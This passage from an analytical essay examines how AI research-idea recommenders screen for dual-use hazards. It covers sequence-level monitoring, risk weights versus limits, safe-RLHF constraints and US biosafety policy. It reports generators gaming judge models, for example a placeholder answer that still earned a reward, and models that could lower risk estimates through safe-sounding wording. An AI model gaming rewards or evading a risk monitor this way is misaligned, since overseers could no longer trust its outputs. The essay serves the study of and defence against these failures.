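A screen that examines ideas one at a time can miss a danger that appears only when they are combined. In one SciTrace task, an agent looked up the genome of a disease-causing bacterium, searched it for antibiotic resistance genes and requested a protein's predicted structure. SafeScientist's monitor approved each step. SciTrace treated the combined steps as a possible route to engineered resistance and steered the agent toward a harmless laboratory strain.

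Its remedy is to score each step by the whole sequence. The risk score is

$$s = 0.4\,h + 0.4\,c + r,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the request itself is harmful, $c$ is 1 if the step completes a dangerous combination, and $r$ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how safe the step is in isolation. Otherwise $h$ and $c$ are 0. The system allows a step that scores below 0.4, modifies one that scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and blocks anything higher. In the bacterial example, only $c$ was 1, so the score was 0.4 and the system proposed a safer version.

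Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every step but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace intervened in 63 of them, or 79%. It caught 15 of 18 in biology but 9 of 14 in information science. In one task it missed, an agent auditing an institution's records looked up its staff, then their publications, then their pay bands. Each search was routine, but together they produced a sensitive profile of every employee. The group suggests the check works less well in information science because they designed it around physical materials.

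The experiment shows that looking at sequences helps, but it doesn't show how often doing so interrupts harmless work. The bacterial task was a request for help designing new treatments, and a researcher developing an antibiotic might well take the same three steps. Switching to a harmless strain could make some of that research less useful.

This problem is harder for a recommender, because two ideas that are dangerous only in combination may go to different laboratories. SciTrace's record covers a single project. Comparing every pair among 1,000 recommended ideas would require 499,500 checks, and a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 25,000 false alarms. Designers would need to limit the comparison, perhaps to ideas that already have a mild warning.

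### Overlooked ideas and avoided ones

A search for neglected research can lead to experiments that scientists have deliberately left alone. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a search for directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to combinations of 273 recurring concepts. One model estimates how plausibly a set of concepts would appear in the same paper, which they call coherence. Another estimates how close the set is to the past work of existing groups of authors, which they call availability. The search ranks each combination by

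$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U,$$

where $z_C$ and $z_U$ measure how far its coherence and its unavailability lie above average, in standard deviations. A higher $\beta$ favours less familiar ideas, and the group's main experiments used 0.7.

Suppose someone applied this method to biology and found two combinations, both one standard deviation above average in coherence and two above average in unavailability. Both would score $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.7$. One might be a vaccine production method that nobody has considered, and the other an experiment that virologists have discussed privately and rejected as too dangerous. The method can't distinguish them, because it estimates availability from publications, and researchers who drop a dangerous idea usually publish nothing about it.

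Artiles and colleagues warn that in dual-use fields, the ideas researchers avoid are "exactly what a low-availability search could surface". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to speed up defences, because neglected defences are often the most useful ones to recommend.

Their first remedy is to use the method only on literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk. They say extending it to a dual-use field would require a dedicated safety analysis. They also recommend screening both the combinations and the finished proposals before release, instead of relying on refusals by the language model that writes the proposals.

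Screening may not be enough. Suppose the search raised the share of hazardous ideas from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a screen caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 1 in 940 of the ideas it passed would still be hazardous, roughly the same share as in an ordinary list with no screen. Restricting the subject matter is therefore the stronger protection, although it would also exclude an overlooked vaccine. A catalogue of experiments that scientists have decided against would help distinguish hazardous ideas from overlooked ones, but publishing it would be dangerous.

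### When the list itself is a hazard

The same is true of any accurate list of flagged ideas. A good screen saves a malicious reader much of the work of searching tens of thousands of abstracts and understanding them well enough to pick out the few dangerous ones. If only 1.8% of the flags are correct, the list is mostly false alarms, but a second review that raises the figure to 24% makes it more useful to both safety reviewers and malicious readers. Written reasons for each flag add to the danger because they may explain how someone could misuse the idea.

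A recommender's list may be more sensitive than a list of published papers, since some of its ideas will be new. The recommender's records need protection too. Co-Scientist logs all its activity and the detailed reasoning behind its safety decisions. These logs help auditors but may also preserve the hypotheses it withheld as too dangerous.

The usual remedy is to restrict access. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 tests of how AI agents handle biosecurity risks, makes two paired examples public and restricts access to the full set. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) adds information to its test questions so that developers can give different users different levels of access. Sharma and colleagues propose making papers' summaries open but limiting detailed methods to authenticated researchers, an approach some genetic databases already use.

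But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others could check the results. Their case for openness is fairly strong because the abstracts were already public. For unpublished ideas, a developer could publish error rates and harmless examples, and let vetted reviewers inspect the flags. The developer could also explain to each scientist why their idea was flagged, without showing them anyone else's flags.

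### What training would require

Training such a model first requires a collection of labelled ideas, but most of the biological labels described here apply to finished papers or to questions that people might ask a chatbot. BioTIER, for example, sorts 542 prompts chosen by experts into potential catastrophes, other dual-use biomedical research and related biology. Graded labels like these suit a recommender better than a simple yes or no, because a remote concern and a potential catastrophe call for different responses. The collection should also include harmless ideas that sound alarming, or the model may learn to flag ideas because of their vocabulary.

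Rarity makes these labels expensive. With 100 known hazardous ideas, a test that found a 90% catch rate would have a margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If 1 idea in 1,000 is hazardous, experts would have to read about 100,000 random ideas to find 100 hazardous ones. Developers will therefore have to look for hazardous examples deliberately, and then account for hazards being far more common in their test than in real use. A screen whose flags are right 95% of the time on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless ideas may still raise mostly false alarms in practice.

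Experts will also disagree, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did about which proposals were better. Developers often settle such disputes by taking the majority view, but this discards useful information. Suppose three of five experts consider an idea hazardous. A label of "hazardous" would train the model to be certain, although two experts think it is wrong. Instead, developers can use the share $p = 0.6$ as the target. If the model gives probability $q$ that an expert would call the idea hazardous, a standard training penalty is

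$$L = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. The model then learns to report 60%, and the idea can go to a person because experts would probably disagree about it. Developers should also keep the experts' reasons, since two people may agree that an experiment is possible but disagree about whether anyone could misuse it.

Finally, a test should use research published after the training data ends. If old papers were split at random, a model could score well by recognising familiar dangers, but a recommender has to judge new ones. Artiles and colleagues provide a good example, although they predicted research directions rather than hazards. They built their concepts and models using only papers published before 2025, then ranked 1.14 million combinations of three concepts. With $\beta$ at zero, the top 10,000 contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025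 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of those 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper, just over twice the number expected by chance. A hazard test should also report results on unfamiliar ideas separately, because good results on familiar ones could hide failures on the new ideas for which the screen matters most.

Later papers can't supply the hazard labels by themselves. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which trains a model to write proposals that resemble later publications, cautions that a match does not show that a proposal benefits society. The absence of an accident also does not show that an experiment was safe, since a one-in-a-million risk will almost never produce one. Experts would need to reassess the danger after seeing the results, then compare their judgements with the model's flags on the original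 ideas. This test would still leave out ideas that scientists considered too dangerous to pursue.

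## Should safety be a weight, a limit or a warning?

Designers of a recommender that estimates each idea's risk must decide how that estimate affects the ranking. They can subtract it from the predicted impact, remove every idea above a maximum risk, or attach a risk flag without changing the order. They can also show several rankings side by side. These designs can put different ideas first even when the estimates are the same, so choosing one partly means deciding which risks are worth taking.

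### One list ranked four ways

Suppose a recommender has three ideas. C is protective, so its risk is negative.

| Idea | Predicted impact $I$ | Predicted risk $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −3 |

With a safety weight $w$, each idea's score is

$$S = I - wR,$$

which gives $10-4w$ for A, $8-w$ for B and $5+3w$ for C. A leads while $w$ is below 2/3, B leads from 2/3 to 3/4, and C leads above 3/4.

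| Safety weight | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | C, B, A |

B leads only within a narrow range of weights, and by very little. At a weight of 0.7, estimating A's risk at 3.8 instead of 4 would put A back in front.

The weight also needs a fixed unit of risk. Some systems rescale scores by how much they vary within a list. If designers did this with risk, adding a fourth idea with a risk of 40 would make the standard deviation about six times as large. With the same weight, risk would then count for about a sixth as much in the choice between A, B and C, even if nobody seriously considered the fourth idea.

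A limit of $R = 2$ removes A, so B comes first and C second. Any limit from 1 up to just below 4 gives the same result, so the exact setting matters much less for the limit than for the weight. But under this limit, C gets no credit for protecting people, and a risk of 2 counts the same as zero. A laboratory could also split A into two projects, each with an impact of 5 and a risk of 2, and both would pass.

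A warning leaves the order as A, B, C and puts a flag on A. If a reader who sees the flag chooses B instead with probability $h$, the expected risk is $4-3h$. A flag that changes the choice half the time reduces the expected risk from 4 to 2.5. In an automatic loop that takes the first idea and ignores flags, the risk stays at 4.

A display could show the rankings for weights of 0, 0.7 and 1 side by side. Each list would have a different idea at the top, so readers could see that the best choice depends on how much they care about risk. The display could also leave out any idea that has both less impact and more risk than another. For example, an idea with an impact of 7 and a risk of 2 loses to B at any weight of zero or more. But the designers still have to choose which list appears first, and a program that acts on the results needs a single order.

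### The values behind each design

If safety is a weight, enough impact can make up for any risk. At a weight of 0.7, an idea with a risk of 100 would beat B if its impact were above 77.3. A risk limit of 2 would exclude that idea whatever its impact. No finite weight can express the view that researchers may never impose certain dangers on strangers. But people who think a cure for cancer could justify a risk of 2.1 would reject the limit.

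A warning leaves the decision to the reader, but it isn't neutral, because predicted impact still determines which idea the reader sees first. Showing several rankings lets the reader see the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

Adjusting a single weight also can't always produce a reasonable compromise, such as moderate risk with fairly high impact. Suppose B's impact were 7.8 instead of 8. At a weight of 5/7, A and C would tie at about 7.14, and B would score 7.09. A would lead at every lower weight and C at every higher one, so B would never come first, though B would still win under a limit of 2.

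### Prices and caps

Economists have long debated a similar choice about pollution. A government can tax each tonne, much as a safety weight lowers an idea's score for each unit of risk, or it can cap the number of tonnes. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two methods can achieve the same result if the government knows all the costs and benefits, and if the cost and benefit curves meet some standard assumptions about their shapes. The example in which B has an impact of 7.8 breaks an assumption of this kind, so a limit can choose B when no weight can.

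The methods differ when the government is uncertain. A tax fixes the cost of each extra tonne but not the number of tonnes, while a cap does the reverse. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight might attract too few planes, which would be a disaster, so ordering the right number is better even if it wastes some money.

A tax on emissions generally works better than a cap if each extra tonne causes about the same damage, while a cap works better if the damage per tonne rises steeply compared with the cost of avoiding it. Pizer observes in *Climate Change Catastrophes* that arguments for pricing carbon usually assume that each tonne does roughly the same damage.

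Suppose a funder compares ideas that each have a risk of 4 with a harmless alternative that has an impact of 5. If risk has a weight of 1, a risky idea needs an impact above 9 to be chosen. Ten ideas qualify in an ordinary year and thirty in an unusually productive one, so total risk rises from 40 to 120. If each unit of risk does the harm that the weight implies, the extra projects are worthwhile. But if the harm becomes catastrophic once total risk passes 50, the funder would do better to stop at twelve projects, even though this means giving up eighteen promising ones in the productive year.

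A limit on each idea's risk does not cap the total risk. Thirty projects with a risk of 2 each would all stay within the limit, but together they would create a risk of 60. To control the total, the funder needs a risk budget that covers all its projects. Suppose it must choose two of the three original ideas and keep their total risk at or below 2.

| Pair | Total impact | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
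| A and B | 18 | 5 |
| A and C | 15 | 1 |
| B and C | 13 | −2 |

The budget favours A and C, whereas a limit of 2 on each idea would leave only B and C. Under the budget, C's protection offsets A's danger. That is reasonable only if C protects the same people from the same danger and arrives in time. A better flu vaccine, for example, doesn't offset the risk from a new toxin.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that one well-known argument for caps assumes a fixed tax rate. They conclude that a tax is better if the government can charge more per tonne as the harm rises, or correct the rate when it turns out to be wrong. A recommender could apply the same idea by subtracting $0.2R^2$ from an idea's score when its risk $R$ is positive, and adding half a point for each unit of risk that the idea removes. B would then lead with 7.8, ahead of A with 6.8 and C with 6.5. An idea with a risk of 10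 would lose 20 points, so this penalty offers much of the protection of a limit without a sudden cut-off.

The harm is hard to measure. Baumol and Oates, in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, warned that taxes equal to the marginal damage had rarely proved feasible. A limit can require less information. Weitzman points out that the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has adopted a particular technology. Similarly, a biologist may be able to tell that an experiment would make a virus spread more easily without knowing whether to rate its risk 3 or 5.

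People also disagree about the size of the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on AI developers can't achieve the best outcome when beliefs about risk differ and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A recommender could do something similar by ranking a small, contained experiment above the full project. This would help only if the small experiment were itself safe, and it would not be safe if the danger lay in creating a new virus at all.

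Gans finds that charging for harm usually works better than restricting research. This is a reason to use limits sparingly, except where the first accident could be irreversible.

### A tax with a research subsidy

Penalising dangerous ideas may not be enough to produce protective ones. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studies a similar problem in a model economy with clean and dirty technologies. "Directed technical change" means that economic incentives influence which technologies researchers improve. Researchers in the model build on earlier inventions and choose the more profitable technology. The dirty technology starts with a larger market and a technical lead, so it attracts the research and its lead grows. Without intervention, the economy typically ends in environmental disaster.

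Nuclear power shows how such a lead can arise. According to Gans, heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But designers chose light-water reactors for submarines, and private companies then developed them for power stations while the alternatives fell behind.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce current pollution and a research subsidy to change what scientists work on. A tax could do both, but only at a rate that would distort the economy too much. If clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology, the support can be temporary, because researchers will eventually choose to work on clean technology without it. Delay is costly because dirty technology's lead keeps growing. If clean technology is a weaker substitute, the support must be permanent, and if the two technologies complement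 each other, only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

In *The environment and directed technical change*, a comment on the model, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) argue that the model's own numerical results do not support its conclusions about ambitious climate policy. Their objection concerns climate policy and does not refute the argument for using separate instruments.

The formula $S = I-wR$ uses the same weight to penalize added risk and reward reduced risk. To put C first, the weight must exceed 3/4, which takes more than three points off A's score. Designers could instead subtract 0.3 points for each unit of risk added and add 1.5 points for each unit removed. C, the protective idea, would then lead with 9.5, ahead of A at 8.8 and B at 7.7, and A would lose only 1.2 points to the penalty.

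Using two rates needs a justification, since removing a unit of risk should normally be worth as much as avoiding one. One possible reason, based on the model, is that later researchers can build on protective work, so its value may exceed the immediate reduction in risk. This reason does not apply to a protective project that nobody will develop further.

A higher rank also doesn't fund a project. A funder could subsidize protective research by reserving grants or computing time for it, and would need to identify protective projects but not put an exact number on their effects. Temporary support is most likely to be enough for substitutes, such as a safer way to make the same chemical. A vaccine doesn't replace dangerous virus research the way solar power replaces coal, so support for vaccines may have to continue.

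### Why the safest-looking idea may not be safe

An idea can look safe because it is safe or because the recommender has underestimated its risk. The more ideas the recommender compares, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of such an error.

Suppose an idea generator writes 100 versions of A, each with a true risk of 4. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any one version has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit of 2, but the chance that at least one does is

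$$1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 90\%.$$

On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 1.5, which is 2.5 below the truth. At a safety weight of 0.7, a version with that estimate would score about 8.95 and easily beat B, although its real risk has not changed.

Designers can partly correct for this by moving each estimate toward the average. If true risks have a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $\tau^2$, the errors have a variance of $\sigma^2$, and both are normally distributed, the best guess after seeing an estimate $\hat R$ is

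$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat R - \mu).$$

If the errors in the risk estimates have the same variance as the true risks, an estimate 2 units below the average suggests that the true risk is only 1 unit below it. Correcting for this halves the differences in estimated risk between ideas, and so halves their effect on the ranking. Poor estimates therefore justify a smaller adjustment to the ranking, even for someone who cares a great deal about safety.

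For severe dangers, designers may prefer a safety margin, such as accepting an idea only if its estimated risk plus two standard deviations is at or below the limit. Any one version of A would then have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing, and the chance that any of the 100 passes would be about 0.3%. But B, whose true risk is well below the limit, would pass only 16% of the time. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise B's chance to 50%. To protect the public without rejecting so many good ideas, designers would therefore need better estimates as well as a margin.

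### Learning to sound safe

These calculations assume random errors, but a generator trained to score well with a judge model can find and exploit systematic ones. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Debate as Reward*, when they trained a model to propose solutions to research problems. Their judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same problem and gave a reward of 1 if the methods matched.

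The group tried more than fifty prompts for the judge. The generator earned rewards with ideas that were very long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. In the oddest case, it wrote a placeholder, such as "the answer part", instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, decided that it matched the abstract, and rewarded the generator.

To reduce such errors, Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two analysts that debate the match and an evaluator that decides. They tested each design on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. The single judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the ideas it rewarded deserved it. Precision rose to 0.906 with one analyst and to 1.00 with the full system. This is a large improvement, but the examples came from earlier training runs, and a generator trained against the new judges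 might find new ways to earn undeserved rewards. Even if the full system had rewarded all 177 examples correctly, the result would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%.

The experiment concerned the quality of ideas, but a generator rewarded for low estimated risk could also lower that estimate through wording alone. It could leave out the name of a dangerous organism or call an experiment "defensive" without changing what researchers would do in the laboratory. Vague wording is especially worrying because it can hide the details a reviewer needs.

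Designers could require every proposal to state the organism, materials and scale of the work, and treat missing details as a reason for concern. They could also have another model rewrite proposals in neutral language before scoring, as Gu and colleagues did when they measured scientific taste. A stronger precaution is to keep the risk estimate out of the generator's training and use it only to check finished ideas. Some ideas with underestimated risks would still pass, but the generator would not have been trained to get past the check.

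### Training with more than one reward

If designers include safety in training, even a small weight can have a large effect. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of rewards on mathematics and programming problems. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for correct answers and for answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the results for a small Qwen model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

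| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Self-adjusting weight to enforce a constraint | 22.2% | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The model could always write a short answer, even when it could not solve the problem. With most combinations, it stopped reasoning and guessed. Lowering the weight on brevity to 10% did not prevent this, partly because the training method measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average.

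Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong, and four of them are short. With a brevity reward of 0.1, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answers +1 and the long ones −1. A brevity reward of 0.001 would give the same result, so reducing the weight has no effect here.

Tong and colleagues use the same method to train their idea generator. If eight ideas had the same predicted impact but four sounded safer, even a tiny safety weight could push a generator strongly toward safe-sounding language. A win-rate reward has a similar effect, because an idea that wins by a hundredth of a point gets the same reward as one that wins by five points.

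A weight that works for one model may also fail for another. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave an extra reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up almost always giving negative answers at every weight tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, and smaller weights only delayed this. A 4-billion-parameter model avoided the problem at a weight of 0.1.

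Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also found weights unreliable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded this limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Their method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that meets both requirements can earn more than one that meets only one. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, and it failed as badly as simply adding the rewards, possibly because their limit of 200 tokens left much less room for reasoning than 4,000 did. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which proposes another way to normalise rewards, cautions that its method does not correct a biased or badly chosen reward.

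Both groups had more success when they made the easier reward depend on the harder one. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers for staying within the length limit only if they were correct. With their method, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight also had more predictable effects after this change.

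Applied to research ideas, Li and colleagues' version of the rule would be

$$r = g \times \frac{1+\lambda a}{1+\lambda},$$

where $g$ is 1 if an idea passes a safety check and 0 if it fails, $a$ is 1 if the idea is promising and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for promise. With $\lambda = 1$, an unsafe idea earns nothing, a safe but dull one earns 0.5, and a safe and promising one earns 1. This amounts to a limit on risk with a ranking by impact among the ideas that pass.

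If designers swapped the two conditions, a promising but dangerous idea would earn 0.5 and a safe but dull one would earn nothing. To choose which reward comes first, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, since shortcuts tend to change its behaviour more. Their method chose correctness in every test. But they warn that a small change does not guarantee agreement with what people want, so designers can't use the method to determine whether safety should come before impact.

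### Limits during training

Another approach trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. In Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, one model scores the helpfulness $r$ of an answer and another scores its harmfulness $c$. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d),$$

where $d$ is the limit. The weight $\lambda$ rises while average harm exceeds $d$ and falls when harm is below it. The limit therefore works through a weight that adjusts itself.

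An average limit can allow individual ideas that are far above it. Suppose a recommender picks the leading idea from A, B and C in each round, with a limit of 2 on average risk. After each round, it changes the weight by a tenth of the difference between the chosen idea's risk and the limit. Starting from a weight of 0.3, it chooses A, A, B, A and C, returns to 0.3 and repeats the cycle. The average risk is

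$$\frac{4+4+1+4-3}{5} = 2.$$

The system meets its limit exactly, yet it recommends A in three rounds out of five. Limiting only average harm may be acceptable for small harms that add up, but it would be a poor way to prevent a single catastrophe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of harm instead of only the average.

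*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety margin and a final test to Safe RLHF. During training, the average harm plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. The margin is larger than an ordinary confidence interval because repeated checks on the same data make some models look safe by luck. The procedure then tests the finished model on prompts set aside at the start. If the upper estimate of the model's average harm is too high, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

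In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the harm limit. The group also tried five increasingly strict limits, once each. Ordinary Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, while the new method met all five. The extra caution did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and rated the new method's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

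The guarantee covers only the harm that the scoring model measures, on prompts like those used in the test. That similarity is hard to achieve in a search for neglected research, which is meant to produce unfamiliar ideas. Still, a recommender could copy the final test and the option to return nothing, because a system that must always recommend something will choose the least bad idea even when every idea is unacceptable.

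### Matching the design to the harm

A weight suits small harms that people can compare, such as minor laboratory injuries and brief service outages. Mistakes do little damage, and after enough projects, designers can check whether their estimates were right and adjust the weight. A curved penalty is better if the harm grows faster than the score.

A limit suits rare catastrophes, because nobody can correct the weight by trial and error if the first mistake kills millions of people. The limit should apply to each project, and to their combined risk if many projects could add to the same danger. A clear description of the forbidden work is often more reliable than a numerical limit, since an estimated probability of one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Excluding a few valuable projects is easier to justify when the list of forbidden experiments is short.

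A warning is usually the better choice when safety estimates are poor. If most flags are false alarms, as they would be for a rare hazard, a limit would exclude many harmless ideas for each dangerous one, whereas a mistaken warning takes some of a reviewer's time. An automatic system would have to stop at a flagged idea until someone reviewed it.

One recommender can use all three designs. If A's risk of 4 means a few minor injuries, the recommender can use a weight to compare them with A's impact. If it means a small chance of a pandemic, the recommender should use a limit to remove A, however promising A is. And if the 4 is a guess that could as easily be 0 or 20, the recommender should flag A and ask an expert to look at the experiment.

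## Who should set the weights?

Someone has to choose the safety weight, list the experiments that the system may not recommend and decide which ideas need a warning. Governments and funders wrote the existing rules for people who propose experiments, so most of these rules take effect only after a recommender has produced its list. Until then, the developer makes these choices, partly shared with the user in systems that have configurable safeguards, such as Co-Scientist.

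### American rules on dangerous biology

The United States has rewritten its rules on dangerous biology twice in just over two years. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set up two categories, one for dual-use research of concern and one for experiments that could give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic. It required researchers to check for such work from the proposal stage onward, and it allowed only a senior official to approve funding for the second category. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

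One day before that date, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It provided for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took 441 days.

The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July. It defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, whatever the organism. They include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. A project can't receive federal money if it has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could do serious harm to society. If a project might meet that definition, an independent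 body must review it first.

Researchers first judge whether their project meets the definitions, and must state their answer in writing before applying for funding. Their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. Researchers who make a false statement can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that deny any danger, leaving the rest to the agencies' checks.

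Although the policy is a ban, according to a footnote, readers applying it should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against its possible harm to society. The policy doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so the researcher and a committee at the same institution have to decide in their first analysis.

Agencies had until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

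The policy hardly applies to recommenders. A recommender can put a forbidden experiment at the top of its list without breaking the policy, which applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent, even if the idea came from a computer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation "of concern" is involved. The 2024 policy it replaced had encouraged institutions to oversee such work voluntarily. The new policy sets up an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, but, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out, it does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

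### Rules that reach other fields

Research funders often review the ethics of proposals in every subject. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Both list "ethics and responsible research and innovation" among six main criteria. A proposal to make AI systems more capable would face that criterion, but reviewers can apply it by considering consent and data protection without asking who might misuse the result.

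Conferences usually ask about the consequences of research later, when the work is finished. Among the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020, and ICML has offered authors a stock sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, none of which they need to highlight. Security conferences have become stricter. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito compared the 2026 rules of six, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list either their safeguards or the remaining risks.

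AI developers' usage policies apply earliest, because they cover what a person may ask a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid using their models to develop biological weapons. These policies don't treat ordinary capability research as a danger to the public, as one would expect from companies whose business is that research.

| Rule | When it first applies | Does it cover AI capability research? |
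|---|---|---|
| 2026 US biology policy | When a researcher prepares a proposal | No |
| British councils' ethics criterion | When a researcher applies for a grant | Yes, as part of a general judgement |
| Machine-learning impact statements | When authors submit a paper | Yes, but authors assess themselves |
| Security conferences' ethics rules | When authors submit a paper | Only in papers sent to those conferences |
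| AI developers' usage policies | When someone asks a model for ideas | Not as a danger to the public |

Most rules that apply to the idea itself are therefore private, and those that cover capability research depend mostly on what researchers choose to disclose.

### How well researchers assess themselves

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from work on AI agents that break into computer systems, a clear case of dual-use research where the danger is obvious. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced such agents.

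The two researchers scored each paper on 11 points taken from an established set of ethical principles and the conferences' 2026 rules. They found that 57% of the papers recognised that the work could serve attackers, while 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers in particular. Counting generic advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share with a countermeasure from 15% to 33%. Of the papers that recognised the danger, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure.

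In 91% of the papers, the researchers described how they had kept the agent from causing damage during the experiment, for example by running it in an isolated network, so the missing safeguards were not due to a general lack of care. They said much less about protecting strangers after publication. One would expect this if researchers suffer the consequences of an accident in the laboratory but not those of later misuse.

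Researchers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and gave a decision to proceed in only 7% of the papers. In nine papers, the researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the company that made the model. Researchers noted in only two papers that better models would make the agent more dangerous as well as more useful, although a recommender's risk estimate would depend heavily on that kind of forecast.

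Happe and Cito could see only what the papers reported, so they may have missed precautions that some researchers took but didn't mention. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules. Happe and Cito doubt that those rules will close the gap, because authors can meet most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. A recommender that asked its users to rate the risk of their own ideas would probably have the same problem, because users might rate the risk honestly and then choose the risky idea anyway.

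### Polanyi and Kitcher

The philosophy of science offers two opposing answers to who should direct research. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists should direct themselves. He compared science to a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if everyone can see the whole table and respond whenever someone else fits a piece. A director who assigned the pieces would slow them down, because nobody knows in advance where the next opening will appear.

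Polanyi supported this with a story about his own lack of foresight. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer science toward useful results by predicting them. But these two eminent thinkers also failed to foresee a catastrophic danger, which is some reason not to let scientists set the safety weight by themselves.

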